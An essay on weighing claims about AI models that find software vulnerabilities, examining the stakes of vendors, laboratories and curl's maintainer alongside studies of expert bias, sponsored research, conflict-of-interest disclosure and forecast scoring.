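The table shows which way each position is likely to pull a speaker's claims. The entries are inferences from how people in each position earn money or standing, and an individual may differ.

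| Position | Reasons to want people to think AI is strong | Reasons to want people to think AI is weak | Likely overall pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory staff | Sales, investment, pride in the model | Fear of regulation, or of blame for attacks | Strong, above all for their own newest model |
| Sellers of AI scanners | Their product is AI | A laboratory's own model may do the same job | Strong for AI in general, weak for one laboratory's lead |
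| Sellers of rival scanners built on older methods | Worried customers spend more on checking code | AI may replace the product | Weak on finding flaws, strong on the threat |
| Human penetration-testing firms, which break into clients' networks to test them | Worried clients order more tests | Clients may replace the testers with AI | Weak on replacing people, strong on the threat |
| Partners with early access | Their access looks more valuable, and they may want to keep it | Flaws found in their own products embarrass them | Strong |
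| Unpaid maintainers | Recognition of their workload may bring help or funding | Pride in the code, weariness with bad reports | Weak on their own project, otherwise unclear |
| Academics | Striking results attract attention and grants | So does exposing hype | Depends on what they have already published |
| Government institutes | A serious threat justifies their budget, and laboratories control their access | A false alarm costs them credibility | Mildly strong |

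Few speakers have a stake that pulls in only one direction. A company that sells defences gains when customers fear AI attackers, but loses if they decide that an AI laboratory's model can replace its product. It does best if people believe both that criminals with AI are frightening and that a model bought straight from a laboratory won't protect them. Both beliefs may be true, but a reader who hears them together from a vendor should notice how well they suit its business.

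This is also why you have to ask about a particular claim when judging whether a speaker gains from AI looking strong or weak. Aisle sells an AI tool for finding flaws, so it gains if people think AI is good at finding them. It also gains if they think cheaper models can do much of what Mythos Preview does, which is what it reported in April. Someone who asked only whether Aisle benefits from enthusiasm about AI would expect it to have praised Anthropic's model.

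### Stakes in three published statements

Netragard sells penetration tests carried out by people. In April 2026 its founder, Adriel Desautels, published *Claude Mythos and the Hype That Will Get You Breached*. He thinks AI threatens firms that sell "compliance" tests, which clients buy to satisfy a rule, but he expects it to make skilled staff faster at firms that imitate real attackers. Netragard is the second kind of firm, so in his account AI harms its cheaper competitors and helps Netragard. Near the end he tells readers that they can see a real attack path only if a real attacker breaks in or they hire a team that can act like one.

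The article is still worth reading. Desautels is right that AISI's April test network had no defenders, and right about the limits of the OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws. Anyone can confirm these points in AISI's and Anthropic's own accounts. His stake shows in the examples he chooses. When he discusses how much Mythos Preview's findings would help an attacker, he weighs those two flaws rather than the working exploits for Firefox's JavaScript engine, which would have been a harder case for him. He also states flatly that automation is predictable and noisy and gets caught. That may be his experience, but he gives no test results to support it.

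Desautels also quotes an opposing claim from Jason Schmitt, the head of Black Duck, who had told Security Magazine that Mythos appeared able to automate human penetration testing entirely. Black Duck sells software that checks code for flaws, while Desautels sells human testing and says machines can't replace it. Neither is necessarily wrong, but a reader could have guessed both opinions from what their companies sell.

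In the second case, readers learn of the stake at the outset. Alex Kantrowitz interviewed Snehal Antani, the head of the security company Horizon3, for his newsletter Big Technology. Horizon3 sponsored the conversation, and the text includes two notices disclosing this. Antani calls much of the alarm about new models hype and fearmongering. He argues that the models do badly on actively defended networks, citing his own company's research on decoys. Horizon3 sells attack testing that uses AI, and Antani describes its product as an "AI cyber weapon". His position therefore resembles Aisle's. He gains if customers take AI attacks in general seriously, and also if they doubt that an AI lab's model is enough by itself.

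The sponsorship adds a second stake, because the publication was taking money from the man it was questioning. Kantrowitz did press him on how his view squared with the laboratories' warnings, but Horizon3 had still bought a long, friendly setting for its argument. Antani also mentions a stake missing from the table when he says it is "a great time to ask for budget" for anyone who runs security at a company. Fear of AI may help security chiefs get money from their own boards, though they can seem neutral because they buy products rather than sell them.

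Daniel Stenberg, the founder and a lead developer of curl, has a different kind of stake. Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability in its first scan of curl, and Stenberg concluded that the hype had been mainly marketing. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), he wrote that he could not help taking curl's problems personally, because criticism of curl is criticism of decisions he stands behind. That pulls him towards thinking there is little left to find. He also has a financial stake, because curl has been his full-time job since 2019, paid for by companies that buy support contracts.

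His financial stake biases him in a less obvious direction than his pride does. In the same post, he describes a flood of good AI-assisted bug reports that takes up almost all his days, and asks companies to buy more support contracts. He also admits to some jealousy of projects that once shipped a disastrous bug, because the attention brought some of them funding. So although pride gives him a reason to say that AI finds little in curl, he also needs funding, which is a reason to say that AI has made the work overwhelming.

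Stenberg had less reason than Anthropic's partners to please the company for the sake of access. He signed a contract for it but still didn't have it weeks later, and eventually someone else ran the scan and sent him the report. He did have discretion over the result, because he and his colleagues on the curl security team judged whether the report's five "confirmed" vulnerabilities were real. They decided that only one was. But three of the other four concerned behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, which outsiders can look up. The team had also confirmed twelve vulnerabilities for its next release, a record for the project, so it doesn't seem to be in the habit of denying them.

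Knowing which way a speaker's stake pulls makes some statements more credible. Stenberg would like curl to have no flaws, yet he writes that AI tools are much better at finding them than the older tools were. Desautels calls Mythos Preview's findings "real and significant". Both statements go against the speaker's interests, so they deserve more weight than the same words from Anthropic. Antani also concedes that AI lets attackers study a patch and attack the flaw behind it much faster than before. This concession counts for less, because a company that sells attack testing benefits when customers worry about faster attacks. Small concessions can also be an easy way to look fair, so concessions matter most when they would hurt the speaker's interests.

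### Discounting testimony without rejecting arguments

Once a reader has found a stake, it is easy to make too much of it. Logic textbooks call it a circumstantial ad hominem when someone answers a claim by alleging a self-interested motive, and they usually treat it as a fallacy, since the motive has no bearing on whether the claim is true. Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, disagrees. He argues that personal attacks seldom serve as proof that someone's claim is false. Often they are aimed at the speaker's standing, which is fair when the speaker is relying on it. One of his examples is the actress Brigitte Bardot, who appealed for an end to Canada's seal hunt. A critic replied by listing her convictions for inciting hatred. News reports had attributed no argument to her, so her standing was a fair subject. (The critic worked for the Fur Council of Canada and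 had a stake of his own.)

Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, uses "circumstantial ad hominem" more narrowly, for an attack on a speaker whose conduct contradicts his advice. A parent who smokes tells her child that smoking is unhealthy, and the child replies that she smokes herself. The child can reasonably question her sincerity, but he is wrong to dismiss her argument altogether, because she may have good evidence about lung disease. Walton tests such replies by asking, among other things, whether the argument depends on the speaker's credibility, and whether the critic concludes only that this credibility is in doubt or that the claim is false. Both questions apply equally well when the speaker has a stake in the answer.

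AISI itself published the fact that its network had no defenders, so a reader can accept that claim from Desautels without discounting it for his stake. A reader should discount his claim that AI attackers get caught, because it depends on his credibility.

Speakers sometimes object that people should judge their work and ignore their finances. The National Academies committee replied that many people who depend on professional decisions can't judge them, and that those who can may do so only after the damage is done. This is a good reply when a reader has to take someone's word, but it is weaker when she can check the work or someone she trusts already has.

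A speaker's stake in a claim isn't evidence that the claim is false. If Anthropic would have called Mythos Preview a leap whether or not it was one, its announcement should barely change a reader's view of the model in either direction, and she needs other evidence to judge it.

Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that unconscious biases can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant. One precaution is to read the argument before looking up who pays the speaker. Kozlowski (2015), in *Coping with the Conflict-of-Interest Pandemic by Listening to and Doubting Everyone*, suggests assuming that everybody has a conflict of interest, oneself included, and advises researchers not to ignore peer-reviewed work because of one. Vendors' articles have not been peer reviewed, so they need more checking, but they can still point to independent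 evidence. For example, Antani says in his sponsored interview that half of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be under attack remain unpatched two months after the notice. He credits a Verizon report, where readers can look up the figure.

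## How much a stake shifts expert judgement

A reader who knows that an expert has a stake still has to decide how much to discount the testimony. Researchers have measured how far a stake shifts judgement in courtroom experts, medical research and laboratory games played for money. The size of the effect varies, and seems to depend largely on how much room the task leaves for judgement.

### The same files, scored for different clients

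Some American states can hold a sex offender in a hospital after his prison sentence ends if a court finds him too dangerous to release. Psychologists hired by the prosecution and the defence often disagree at these hearings. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, tested whether this is partly because of who hires them. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files, and deceived them about which side they were working for.

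Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes how the experts were deceived. They had free training in two common tools for rating offenders and came back three weeks later to score files for $100 each. A retired lawyer met them for 15 minutes and claimed to work for either the prosecution or the defence. When posing as the defence lawyer, he said that "not every sex offender really poses a high risk of reoffending", according to the blog post *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013). When posing as the prosecutor, he said that the offenders he brought to trial were more dangerous than most. He hinted at future work in both roles. Only four people guessed that something was wrong, and the researchers threw out their scores.

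Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give offenders higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence, with effects of up to d = 0.85. The statistic d is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread within a group. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.85 means that the average expert on the prosecution's side rates an offender as riskier than about 80% of the experts on the defence's side do.

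The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) leaves more room for judgement than the Static-99R. An expert scoring the PCL-R has to decide, for example, whether someone is "glib" or superficially charming, while the Static-99R relies more on recorded facts, such as age and past convictions. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) gives the effect sizes for each tool. The third column below converts them into the chance that a randomly chosen expert from the prosecution's side gives a higher score than one from the defence's side, again assuming a bell curve. This chance would be 50% if there were no effect. The last column, from Pacific Standard, gives the share of all such pairs in which the prosecution's expert scored higher by more than two standard errors, a gap that ordinary measurement error would seldom produce.

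| Tool | Effect size (d) | Chance that the prosecution's expert scores higher | Pairs with a large gap in the prosecution's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCL-R (three files with a clear effect) | 0.55 to 0.85 | 65% to 73% | 29% |
| Static-99R | 0.14 to 0.42 | 54% to 62% | 18% to 20% |

On three of the four files, the effect on scores from the more subjective tool, the PCL-R, was larger than the biggest effect for the Static-99R. The fourth file, which the PCL-R figures leave out, described an offender with so few signs of psychopathy that scores had less room to differ. But this compares only two tools, and the difference between them is less striking in the last column. Accounts also conflict on whether the Static-99R results were statistically significant. Short says they weren't, but according to the blog post they were for one of the four files. The safest reading is that a more objective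 tool reduced the shift but may not have removed it.

Experts can also choose how to present an objective score. Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues (2015), in *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, surveyed 109 experts who evaluate offenders in these cases. The experts reported and interpreted Static-99R scores differently depending on which side they usually worked for.

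In Murrie's experiment, an expert's client influenced her opinion but did not determine it. The average gap between the two sides on the PCL-R was about three points out of 40. For one offender, scores ran from about 12 to 35 on the prosecution's side and from about 17 to 34 on the defence's. Experts with the same client and the same file could therefore disagree by around 20 points. This also makes the 29% figure less dramatic than it sounds. Pacific Standard compares it with an expected rate below 3%, which would hold only if experts agreed as closely as they do in research settings. A rough calculation from the three-point gap and the effect sizes suggests that 12% to 22% of pairs would have been that far apart, in that direction, even if nobody had favoured a client. Someone who hears a single expert therefore has reason to worry about ordinary disagreement as well as about who is paying.

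The researchers could not find out which experts were most susceptible. Experience, specialty and attitudes to sex offenders did not predict it, and a few extreme partisans did not account for the result. In *Can Juries Rely on Forensic Experts?* (Childress, 2013), Murrie said that nearly all experts thought bias towards the client was a problem, but almost none thought they had it themselves. Older experts suspected younger ones, and those employed by the state suspected those in private practice. So a security researcher who says his employer doesn't influence his views may be sincere, but his assurance is very weak evidence.

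### Experts who already agreed

Psychologists use the term "adversarial allegiance" for an expert's tendency to favour the side that hired them. In real trials it is hard to separate from selection, because lawyers can look for experts who already agree with them, and experts can turn down clients they dislike. Murrie and his colleagues ruled out selection by assigning experts to sides at random.

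An earlier study by the same team did not have this protection against selection. Short reports that the team collected PCL-R scores from 23 sexual violence trials in Texas and found that the prosecution's experts scored higher than the defence's by d = 1.03. This is larger than any effect in the experiment, and selection may be one reason. Real experts also spend weeks or months with their lawyers instead of 15 minutes, and may gather different information about the offender, so the difference between the two studies' results does not measure the effect of selection alone.

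Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, looked for selection directly by asking forensic psychologists about their attitudes to the death penalty and whether they would evaluate defendants in capital cases for the prosecution, the defence or the court. Among the 206 who worked where the death penalty existed and answered fully, 68% would accept all three and 20% would accept none. Another 9% would work for the defence, or for the defence and the court, but not for the prosecution, while nobody would work only for the prosecution.

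The experts who refused only the prosecution were the most opposed to the death penalty. They averaged 2.04 on a scale from 1 to 9, where higher numbers mean more support, while those willing to work for anyone averaged 3.33. Neal had expected strong supporters of the death penalty to prefer the prosecution, but found no sign of this. She measured what people said they would do, not what they did. Her results show that some experts choose sides before anyone pays them, though most say they don't.

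Selection can matter a great deal even if no expert changes her mind. Suppose a lawyer consults three neutral experts, whose opinions differ only by chance, and hires the one most favourable to his case. If opinions follow a bell curve, the chosen expert will on average be 0.85 standard deviations more favourable than a typical one, which happens to equal the largest effect in Murrie's experiment. With five experts, the figure rises to 1.16.

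Companies can choose to quote the outside testers whose views suit them. More than 50 organisations got early access to Mythos Preview, so Anthropic had many opinions to choose from, and a journalist who wants a sceptic can ring several people to find one. The selection need not be deliberate. People who expect AI to transform hacking are probably more likely to join AI laboratories, and people who doubt it are probably more likely to found firms that sell human testing.

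An employer's money may have shifted a researcher's judgement, in which case she would have said something else without it. Or the employer may have hired her because she already held the view. Her opinion may then be as well founded as anyone's, but it is not a fair sample of what experts think. Readers can correct for this selection by finding out what experts who weren't quoted believe. What a researcher wrote before taking the job also helps, because her present employer can't have influenced it.

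### Trying to remove the bias

If experts favour their clients without noticing, a more disciplined method might help, such as the analysis of competing hypotheses, which intelligence analysts use. The analyst lists the possible explanations, marks each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each one, and drops evidence that fits them all equally well. She then prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most in its favour.

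In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave the same ambiguous summary of an alleged case of child sexual abuse to 159 people in Germany who knew how to assess whether a witness is credible. Before reading it, each person read a letter and a summary of a phone call from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. About half then used the analysis of competing hypotheses, while the rest followed the usual German procedure, which also requires experts to consider alternative explanations but is less structured.

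Which side people worked for had no statistically significant effect on how credible they rated the allegation, although the result was close (p = .060). It did affect which evidence they called most important. Otzipka and Volbert scored each person's choices from −1 (all favouring the defence) to +1 (all favouring the alleged victim). People working for the defence scored 0.19 lower than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer, a barely significant difference (p = .047).

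The structured method made no significant difference to either measure. People who used it for the defence chose more one-sided evidence than those who didn't (−0.94 against −0.80), though the difference could easily be chance. Otzipka and Volbert suggest that the method has no firm rules for weighing evidence, so it may only organise a biased assessment more neatly.

This is not strong evidence against the method, because more than half of the participants were still students, they did the task online, and the researchers had fewer people than they had planned. But other remedies have also disappointed. Otzipka and Volbert describe experiments in which telling people to look for evidence on both sides, or giving them alternative scenarios, failed to remove the bias. In a small experiment with 38 people, Short found that giving some participants a description of an expert witness's duty to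 the court didn't help either. A table of evidence for and against in a security company's report makes the reasoning easier to check, but it does not show that the company chose the evidence fairly.

The quality of the evidence may matter more than the expert's stake. Short describes an experiment by McAuliff and Arter, who gave 25 expert witnesses a transcript of a police interview with a child. The experts favoured their supposed clients, especially when the interview was not blatantly flawed. Bias has less effect when the facts are plain, which is a good reason to ask security researchers for exploits that run and bugs that maintainers have accepted.

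According to Childress, Murrie suggested that courts appoint more experts themselves, so that neither side hires them. A laboratory could do something similar in security by mixing a new model's bug reports with an older model's and hiding the source from the raters. The raters might still be too generous, but they could not favour the new model unless they guessed which reports it had written.

### Favourable conclusions in sponsored research

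Medicine offers much larger samples, though nobody can assign sponsors to drugs at random. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) covers the 600 most cited trials from those years. Companies fully or partly funded 409 of them. Of the 303 trials funded only by companies, 279 (92.1%) reached a conclusion that favoured the sponsor's treatment, compared with 85 of the 106 (80.1%) that also had other funders.

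Siena and colleagues report an odds ratio of 2.9, which is the odds of a favourable conclusion in the first group (279 to 24, or about 11.6 to 1) divided by the odds in the second (85 to 21, or about 4 to 1). Favourable conclusions were only a little more common in the first group, at 92% of trials compared with 80%, even though the odds ratio is nearly 3. The difference is easier to see in the unfavourable conclusions, which were about 8% of trials in the first group and 20% in the second.

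Both groups had industry money, so the figures compare a lot of company involvement with somewhat less, not companies with independent researchers. Siena and colleagues also say that their results do not necessarily prove bias. A company might fund a trial by itself because it already has good reason to think the drug works. Companies can also influence the result before anyone collects data, for example by testing a drug against a placebo or a weak rival instead of the best available treatment. Similarly, an AI laboratory that compares its new model with its own previous one, or tests it on a network without defenders, may report every number correctly and still have chosen an easy test.

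These trials were difficult to check independently. Companies' own analysts did all the analysis in 37% of the 303 trials funded only by companies, and other researchers could already get the data from just one of the 303. But these trials were more likely than the rest to publish their full protocols, so industry money did not reduce every kind of openness.

Animal research shows that a sponsor's influence need not go in the expected direction. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* (Krauth, Anglemyer and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 63 animal studies of statins, a class of cholesterol-lowering drugs, as a treatment for clogged arteries. Companies had paid for at least part of 19 of them, and other sponsors had paid for 28. Most of the rest did not disclose who had paid.

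| | Some industry funding | Other sponsors only |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion favoured the statin | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 21 of 28 (75.0%) |
| Results favoured the statin | 9 of 19 (47%) | 18 of 25 (72%) |
| Average reduction in disease, in standard deviations | 0.73 | 1.99 |

The industry-funded papers drew favourable conclusions more often, yet their results were less favourable and the average effect they measured was less than half as large. With so few studies, either of the first two differences could be chance. Two of the 19 industry-funded papers gave no numerical results, so 47% is a little too low. The difference in effect size is much less likely to be chance, although the independent studies varied widely and companies were the only funders of just three papers.

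Krauth and colleagues suggest that a company may gain from cautious animal studies, because these can save it from paying for a failed human trial. Once human trials begin, the company has more to gain from a large effect. They also point out that companies may leave many animal studies unpublished. Nobody knows which explanation is right, but a reader who assumed that industry funding always inflates results would have corrected these in the wrong direction.

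Readers are better off judging what researchers measured separately from what they concluded. The number of exploits that Mythos Preview produced in Anthropic's Firefox experiment is a measurement. When Anthropic's researchers call the model a "step-change", they are interpreting that and other measurements. The one vulnerability that Stenberg's team accepted in curl is also a measurement, while his remark that the hype was mainly marketing is a conclusion. A reader can believe both counts and reject both conclusions, or accept Anthropic's conclusion about bugs and Stenberg's about publicity.

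It helps to decide what the numbers support before reading the author's summary. The measurements still need checking, because the choice of what to measure can favour a sponsor as easily as the wording can. In the German experiment, the client had a clearer effect on the evidence people selected than on their final ratings. Bias can enter at either stage, and a reader who finds it at one still knows little about the other.

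### What disclosure does to advice

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found in 2005 that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased, even though many journals and governments ask experts to disclose theirs so that readers can allow for the bias. In their experiments, some people advised others who had to guess, for example, how much money was in a jar of coins. The advisers earned more when the others guessed too high, and they exaggerated more when they had disclosed this than when they hadn't.

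Sah and Loewenstein (2014) ran a new version of the experiment in *Nothing to Declare*, with 97 pairs of people. In each pair, the adviser saw a grid of 900 dots and learned that 409 were filled in. The other person saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 for guessing the number of filled dots to within 10. The adviser earned $5 if the guess was too high and $10 if it was too high by at least 100.

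| | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Average advice | 29 dots too high | 92 dots too high |
| Average guess | 14 dots too high | 100 dots too high |
| Guesses within 10 dots | 27.5% | 13.0% |

People who learned of the conflict said they trusted the advice less, but their guesses were further from the truth, so knowing about the bias was not enough for them to correct for it accurately. The fall in the share of accurate guesses could be due to chance, but the difference in the average guess probably isn't.

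Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, give two possible reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. They may feel freer to exaggerate once they have warned people, which psychologists call moral licensing. They may also expect others to discount the advice, and exaggerate to compensate. Other experiments suggest that disclosure can also put pressure on listeners to accept the advice, because rejecting it looks like an accusation of dishonesty. Someone reading an article alone feels less of this pressure than a patient facing a doctor.

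Sah and Loewenstein then changed the experiment to let advisers choose between the conflicted payment and one that rewarded them when the other person guessed correctly. When advisers did not have to disclose their choice, 63% took the conflicted payment, and their advice was on average 62 dots too high. When they had to disclose it, 33% took the conflicted payment, and the average fell to 8 dots too high. In a further experiment with university alumni, mandatory disclosure reduced the share who accepted the conflict from 39% to 16%. Voluntary disclosure worked about as well, with 23% accepting it, but the other person was always told if an adviser had chosen not to disclose.

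Disclosure can therefore help by leading people to avoid conflicts of interest, even if it does little for listeners when a conflict remains. A newsletter can refuse sponsorship from a company it is about to interview, and an academic can turn down a consulting fee, but Anthropic's employees have an unavoidable conflict when they assess Mythos Preview. Their affiliation is obvious, but the experiments give no reason to think that this makes their claims more modest.

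Researchers still disagree about how far the harmful effects of disclosure extend beyond the laboratory. Cain and Banker review experiments in which disclosure reduced bias because advisers risked their reputation, could be punished by listeners, or were reminded of a professional duty to put clients first. They object that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. Advisers often knew the range in which the true answer lay, so any advice outside it was plainly a lie. In medicine, a conflicted doctor can usually believe, or at least claim, that the treatment he profits from is also the best one.

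This is a fair point, although Cain has a stake in it too. He helped run the original experiments, and the review defends them against later work that got different results. Its disclosure statement lists no conflicts of interest, presumably because the journal was asking about other kinds. But the argument does not depend on his word, since anyone can compare how the experiments were set up.

Some claims about AI and hacking are easier to check than others. If a company says that maintainers have accepted 112 bugs, the maintainers can contradict it, so a false number would be risky. If it says that its model will change the balance between attackers and defenders, nobody can show that it is lying, and its staff may sincerely believe the claim. Antani's sponsored interview about Horizon3 carried two notices of the sponsorship. These help readers notice the stake, but they don't correct for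 it.

### The missing experiment on security researchers

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which security researchers were told at random that either an AI laboratory or one of its rivals had hired them, and then rated the same exploits or bug reports. Any number for how far a stake shifts their judgement is therefore a guess based on studies of other professions.

The contractors who checked Mythos Preview's severity ratings for Anthropic come closest to a test of whether a stake shifts security researchers' judgement, but only because they did the kind of task such a test would use. No second group rated the same reports for a rival, so their close agreement with the model does not show whether working for Anthropic made any difference. A proper experiment would be fairly easy to run with a set of bug reports, perhaps a hundred experienced researchers and a convincing story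 about who the client is. It could compare their severity ratings with their answers to a more objective question, such as whether a crash can be reproduced.

Murrie's opinion, which he gave about people who work in the justice system, was that the pull towards a client is probably universal in professions that work for one side or the other. He had not established this as a finding, but there are good reasons to expect something similar in security. Severity ratings, forecasts and judgements about whether a bug would matter in practice involve discretion, as scoring the PCL-R does. Security researchers are also often much closer to the client than the experts in the experiment were. An employee with shares in an AI company has far more at stake than someone with $400 and a hint of future work, and she may have spent years among colleagues who share her view.

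The stakes are also less balanced than in court. The prosecution and the defence can each hire an expert, so a judge can expect the experts' biases to pull in opposite directions. When an AI laboratory releases a model to selected partners, most of the people with direct evidence have reasons to lean the same way, so consulting more of them won't cancel out their biases.

Other features of security research should make the effect smaller. Researchers can quickly test whether an exploit runs. Maintainers with no stake in the laboratory can reject a bad report, and rivals are keen to expose exaggeration. By contrast, a psychologist who scores a prisoner's charm too highly may never find out. The difference between the PCL-R and the Static-99R suggests that such checks help a good deal, but only for claims that someone can check. They offer little protection when a researcher predicts what criminals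 will do.

The nearest parallel to a laboratory testing its own model is again in forensic psychology. *Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments?* (2008) compared studies of three tools for predicting whether offenders would commit new crimes. The correlation between predictions and actual reoffending was .37 in studies by the tools' designers and .28 in studies by independent researchers, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The tools had predictive value in both cases, but the correlation was about a third higher when their designers tested them.

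When designers report better results with their own tools than other people do, the cause could be bias, but designers may also know how to use the tools properly. The same doubt applies to Anthropic, whose researchers may get more out of Mythos Preview than outsiders do because they know how to set it up. Either way, a buyer who wants to know how the model will perform in her own company should expect something closer to the independent result. Someone worried about what a highly skilled attacker could do with it has more reason to take the developer's figure seriously.

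The evidence so far supports only a rough ordering. A stake should shift a count of confirmed bugs least, a severity rating more, and a prediction about crime most. Even where Murrie's experiment found its largest effect, the two sides' scores overlapped widely, so a security researcher's track record is a better guide to her judgement than who pays her.

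## Checking the speaker's track record and calibration

Most security researchers who comment on AI have done so for years, on blogs, in interviews and at conferences. Readers can check their old statements to see how often they were right and whether they were overconfident. Calibration is how closely someone's confidence matches how often she is right. If a well-calibrated speaker calls many things 80% likely, about 80% of them happen.

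### Turning public statements into a record

Checking a speaker's track record starts with collecting everything they said about AI over a fixed period, such as two years, with the date of each statement. Starting from a famous blunder, or from the triumph in the speaker's biography, would bias the result. People edit their blogs, so copies that someone else saved at the time are useful.

Many statements can't count toward a speaker's track record because nothing could prove them wrong. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that predictions built on words like "significantly" are much harder to refute than numerical ones, such as a tenfold rise in damage. Nick Adam's remark that the barrier to using models like Mythos would fall quickly is hard to refute because he gave neither a date nor a measure. Amodei did give a deadline of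 6 to 12 months for a botnet capable of taking over the internet, but he said only that AI agents could build one, so he can still claim to be right if none appears. Tait's claim that there is "zero chance" Anthropic's models could copy themselves and run outside the company's control is much bolder, because a single confirmed case would refute it.

A check of a commentator's track record should also count the statements too vague to judge. If 18 of their 20 predictions are too vague, their record consists of two predictions, however impressive the other 18 sounded.

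For each remaining statement, the reader writes down what would make it true and by what date, preferably before checking what happened. Few speakers give probabilities, so the reader has to assign a number to words like "probably" and then check whether a slightly different number would change the verdict. Reports about the present belong on a separate list from forecasts because, as Kahneman and Klein's work on skill suggests, someone may judge the present accurately and still predict badly.

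### The Brier score

The usual way to score forecasts is the Brier score. For each forecast, the reader squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average of these squares. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

Suppose a researcher made three forecasts about AI and hacking.

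| Her probability | What happened | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | It happened (1) | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| 0.8 | It did not (0) | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 |
| 0.3 | It did not (0) | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |

The errors add up to 0.74, and dividing by three gives a score of 0.247. Someone who knew nothing and said 0.5 every time would score 0.25. The researcher gave the correct outcome better than even odds on two of the three questions, but one confident mistake erased nearly all of her advantage over that guesser. If she had said 0.6 instead of 0.8 on that question, her score would have been 0.153.

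A score means little without a baseline. In the spring of 2026, about 15% of the vulnerability reports curl received described real vulnerabilities, according to *High-Quality Chaos*, daily.dev's summary of a post by Daniel Stenberg. Someone who gave every report a 15% chance of being right, without opening any, would be well calibrated and would score about 0.13. That is much better than the researcher's 0.247, but only because the questions were easier. An expert who reads those reports shows skill only if she scores below 0.13.

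Luck also matters when records are short. If 40 commentators each toss a coin to answer three yes-or-no questions, about five will get all three right, and journalists may then call those five. Several forecasts can also depend on one belief. A researcher who expected AI to improve quickly may have been right about finding bugs, writing exploits and breaking into test networks, but this is closer to one success than to three.

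### How Stenberg changed his mind

Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, has written about AI and bug reports since January 2024, and much of what he wrote is specific enough to check. He began with *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, a complaint about AI's effect on curl's bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws. In a passage that Hasnain (2024) quoted the same week, Stenberg said he was sure that AI could eventually find and report flaws productively, but he had yet to see good examples.

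By 6 May 2025, Stenberg had announced a ban on anyone who submitted "AI slop" (worthless machine-written reports). In the announcement, preserved by Willison (2025), he added that curl had not seen "a single valid security report done with AI help". This may have been slightly wrong even then, because people who used AI well did not have to say so before that announcement. It was soon out of date. In May 2026, in one of the posts collected with *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg wrote that AI tools from Aisle, ZeroPath and OpenAI had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months, which means the fixes began around July to September 2025.

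In January 2026 Stenberg announced *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, which he called an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". He still thought AI could be useful for security, though a reader who saw only the headline might have assumed otherwise. According to coverage excerpted in the blog post *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. The summary of his talk soon afterwards at FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers, describes AI as bringing "the worst and the best" at once. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, reported from the talk that AI tools sometimes found flaws that other tools had missed. Stenberg was distinguishing strangers who pasted in whatever a chatbot wrote from skilled researchers with better tools.

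The worthless reports had mostly stopped by April. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg on 3 April describing a change from a "slop tsunami" to a "plain security report tsunami", with many really good reports. On 22 April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that there was no more AI slop. Better models are one possible reason. Another is that curl had stopped paying for reports in February, which gave people less reason to send bad ones. The daily.dev summary mentions an online poll that found the same trend in dozens of other projects, including the Linux kernel and Firefox. The poll is weak evidence, but curl's decision to end its own bounty can't explain the trend in those projects.

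Stenberg's verdict on Mythos Preview in May is harder to score. He saw no evidence that it was noticeably more advanced than earlier tools at finding flaws, though he added that this was one project and that the model might do better elsewhere. The report on that scan listed no memory-safety flaws, which are errors in how a program handles memory, and it counted curl's code for HTTP/2, a protocol for web traffic, among the parts covered. On 15 September, curl received a report of a memory-safety flaw in its HTTP/2 code, which Luna Tong of Anthropic had found with the company's new OSS Scanner. In rare conditions, a malicious server could use the flaw to run its own code on the machine of someone uploading a file. Stenberg called it one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl for a long time. His *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes the service and the disappointing batch of reports it sent curl in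 November.

If the flaw was already in curl in May, one scan was a poor guide to what AI could find there, and Stenberg's caution was better justified than his conclusion. Finding the flaw doesn't settle whether he was wrong about Mythos because, as far as he knows, Anthropic hasn't officially said which model the scanner uses.

Stenberg had also written in May that high-severity flaws in curl were rare, though he didn't rule out more. According to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026), curl had published only two such flaws since 2021, or roughly one every two and a half years. At that rate, the chance of another in the last seven months of 2026 was about 20%, so the one that occurred barely counts against his claim. He did worse on the total. In April he thought curl might publish close to 50 CVEs in 2026, but by November his team had already confirmed 81 vulnerabilities.

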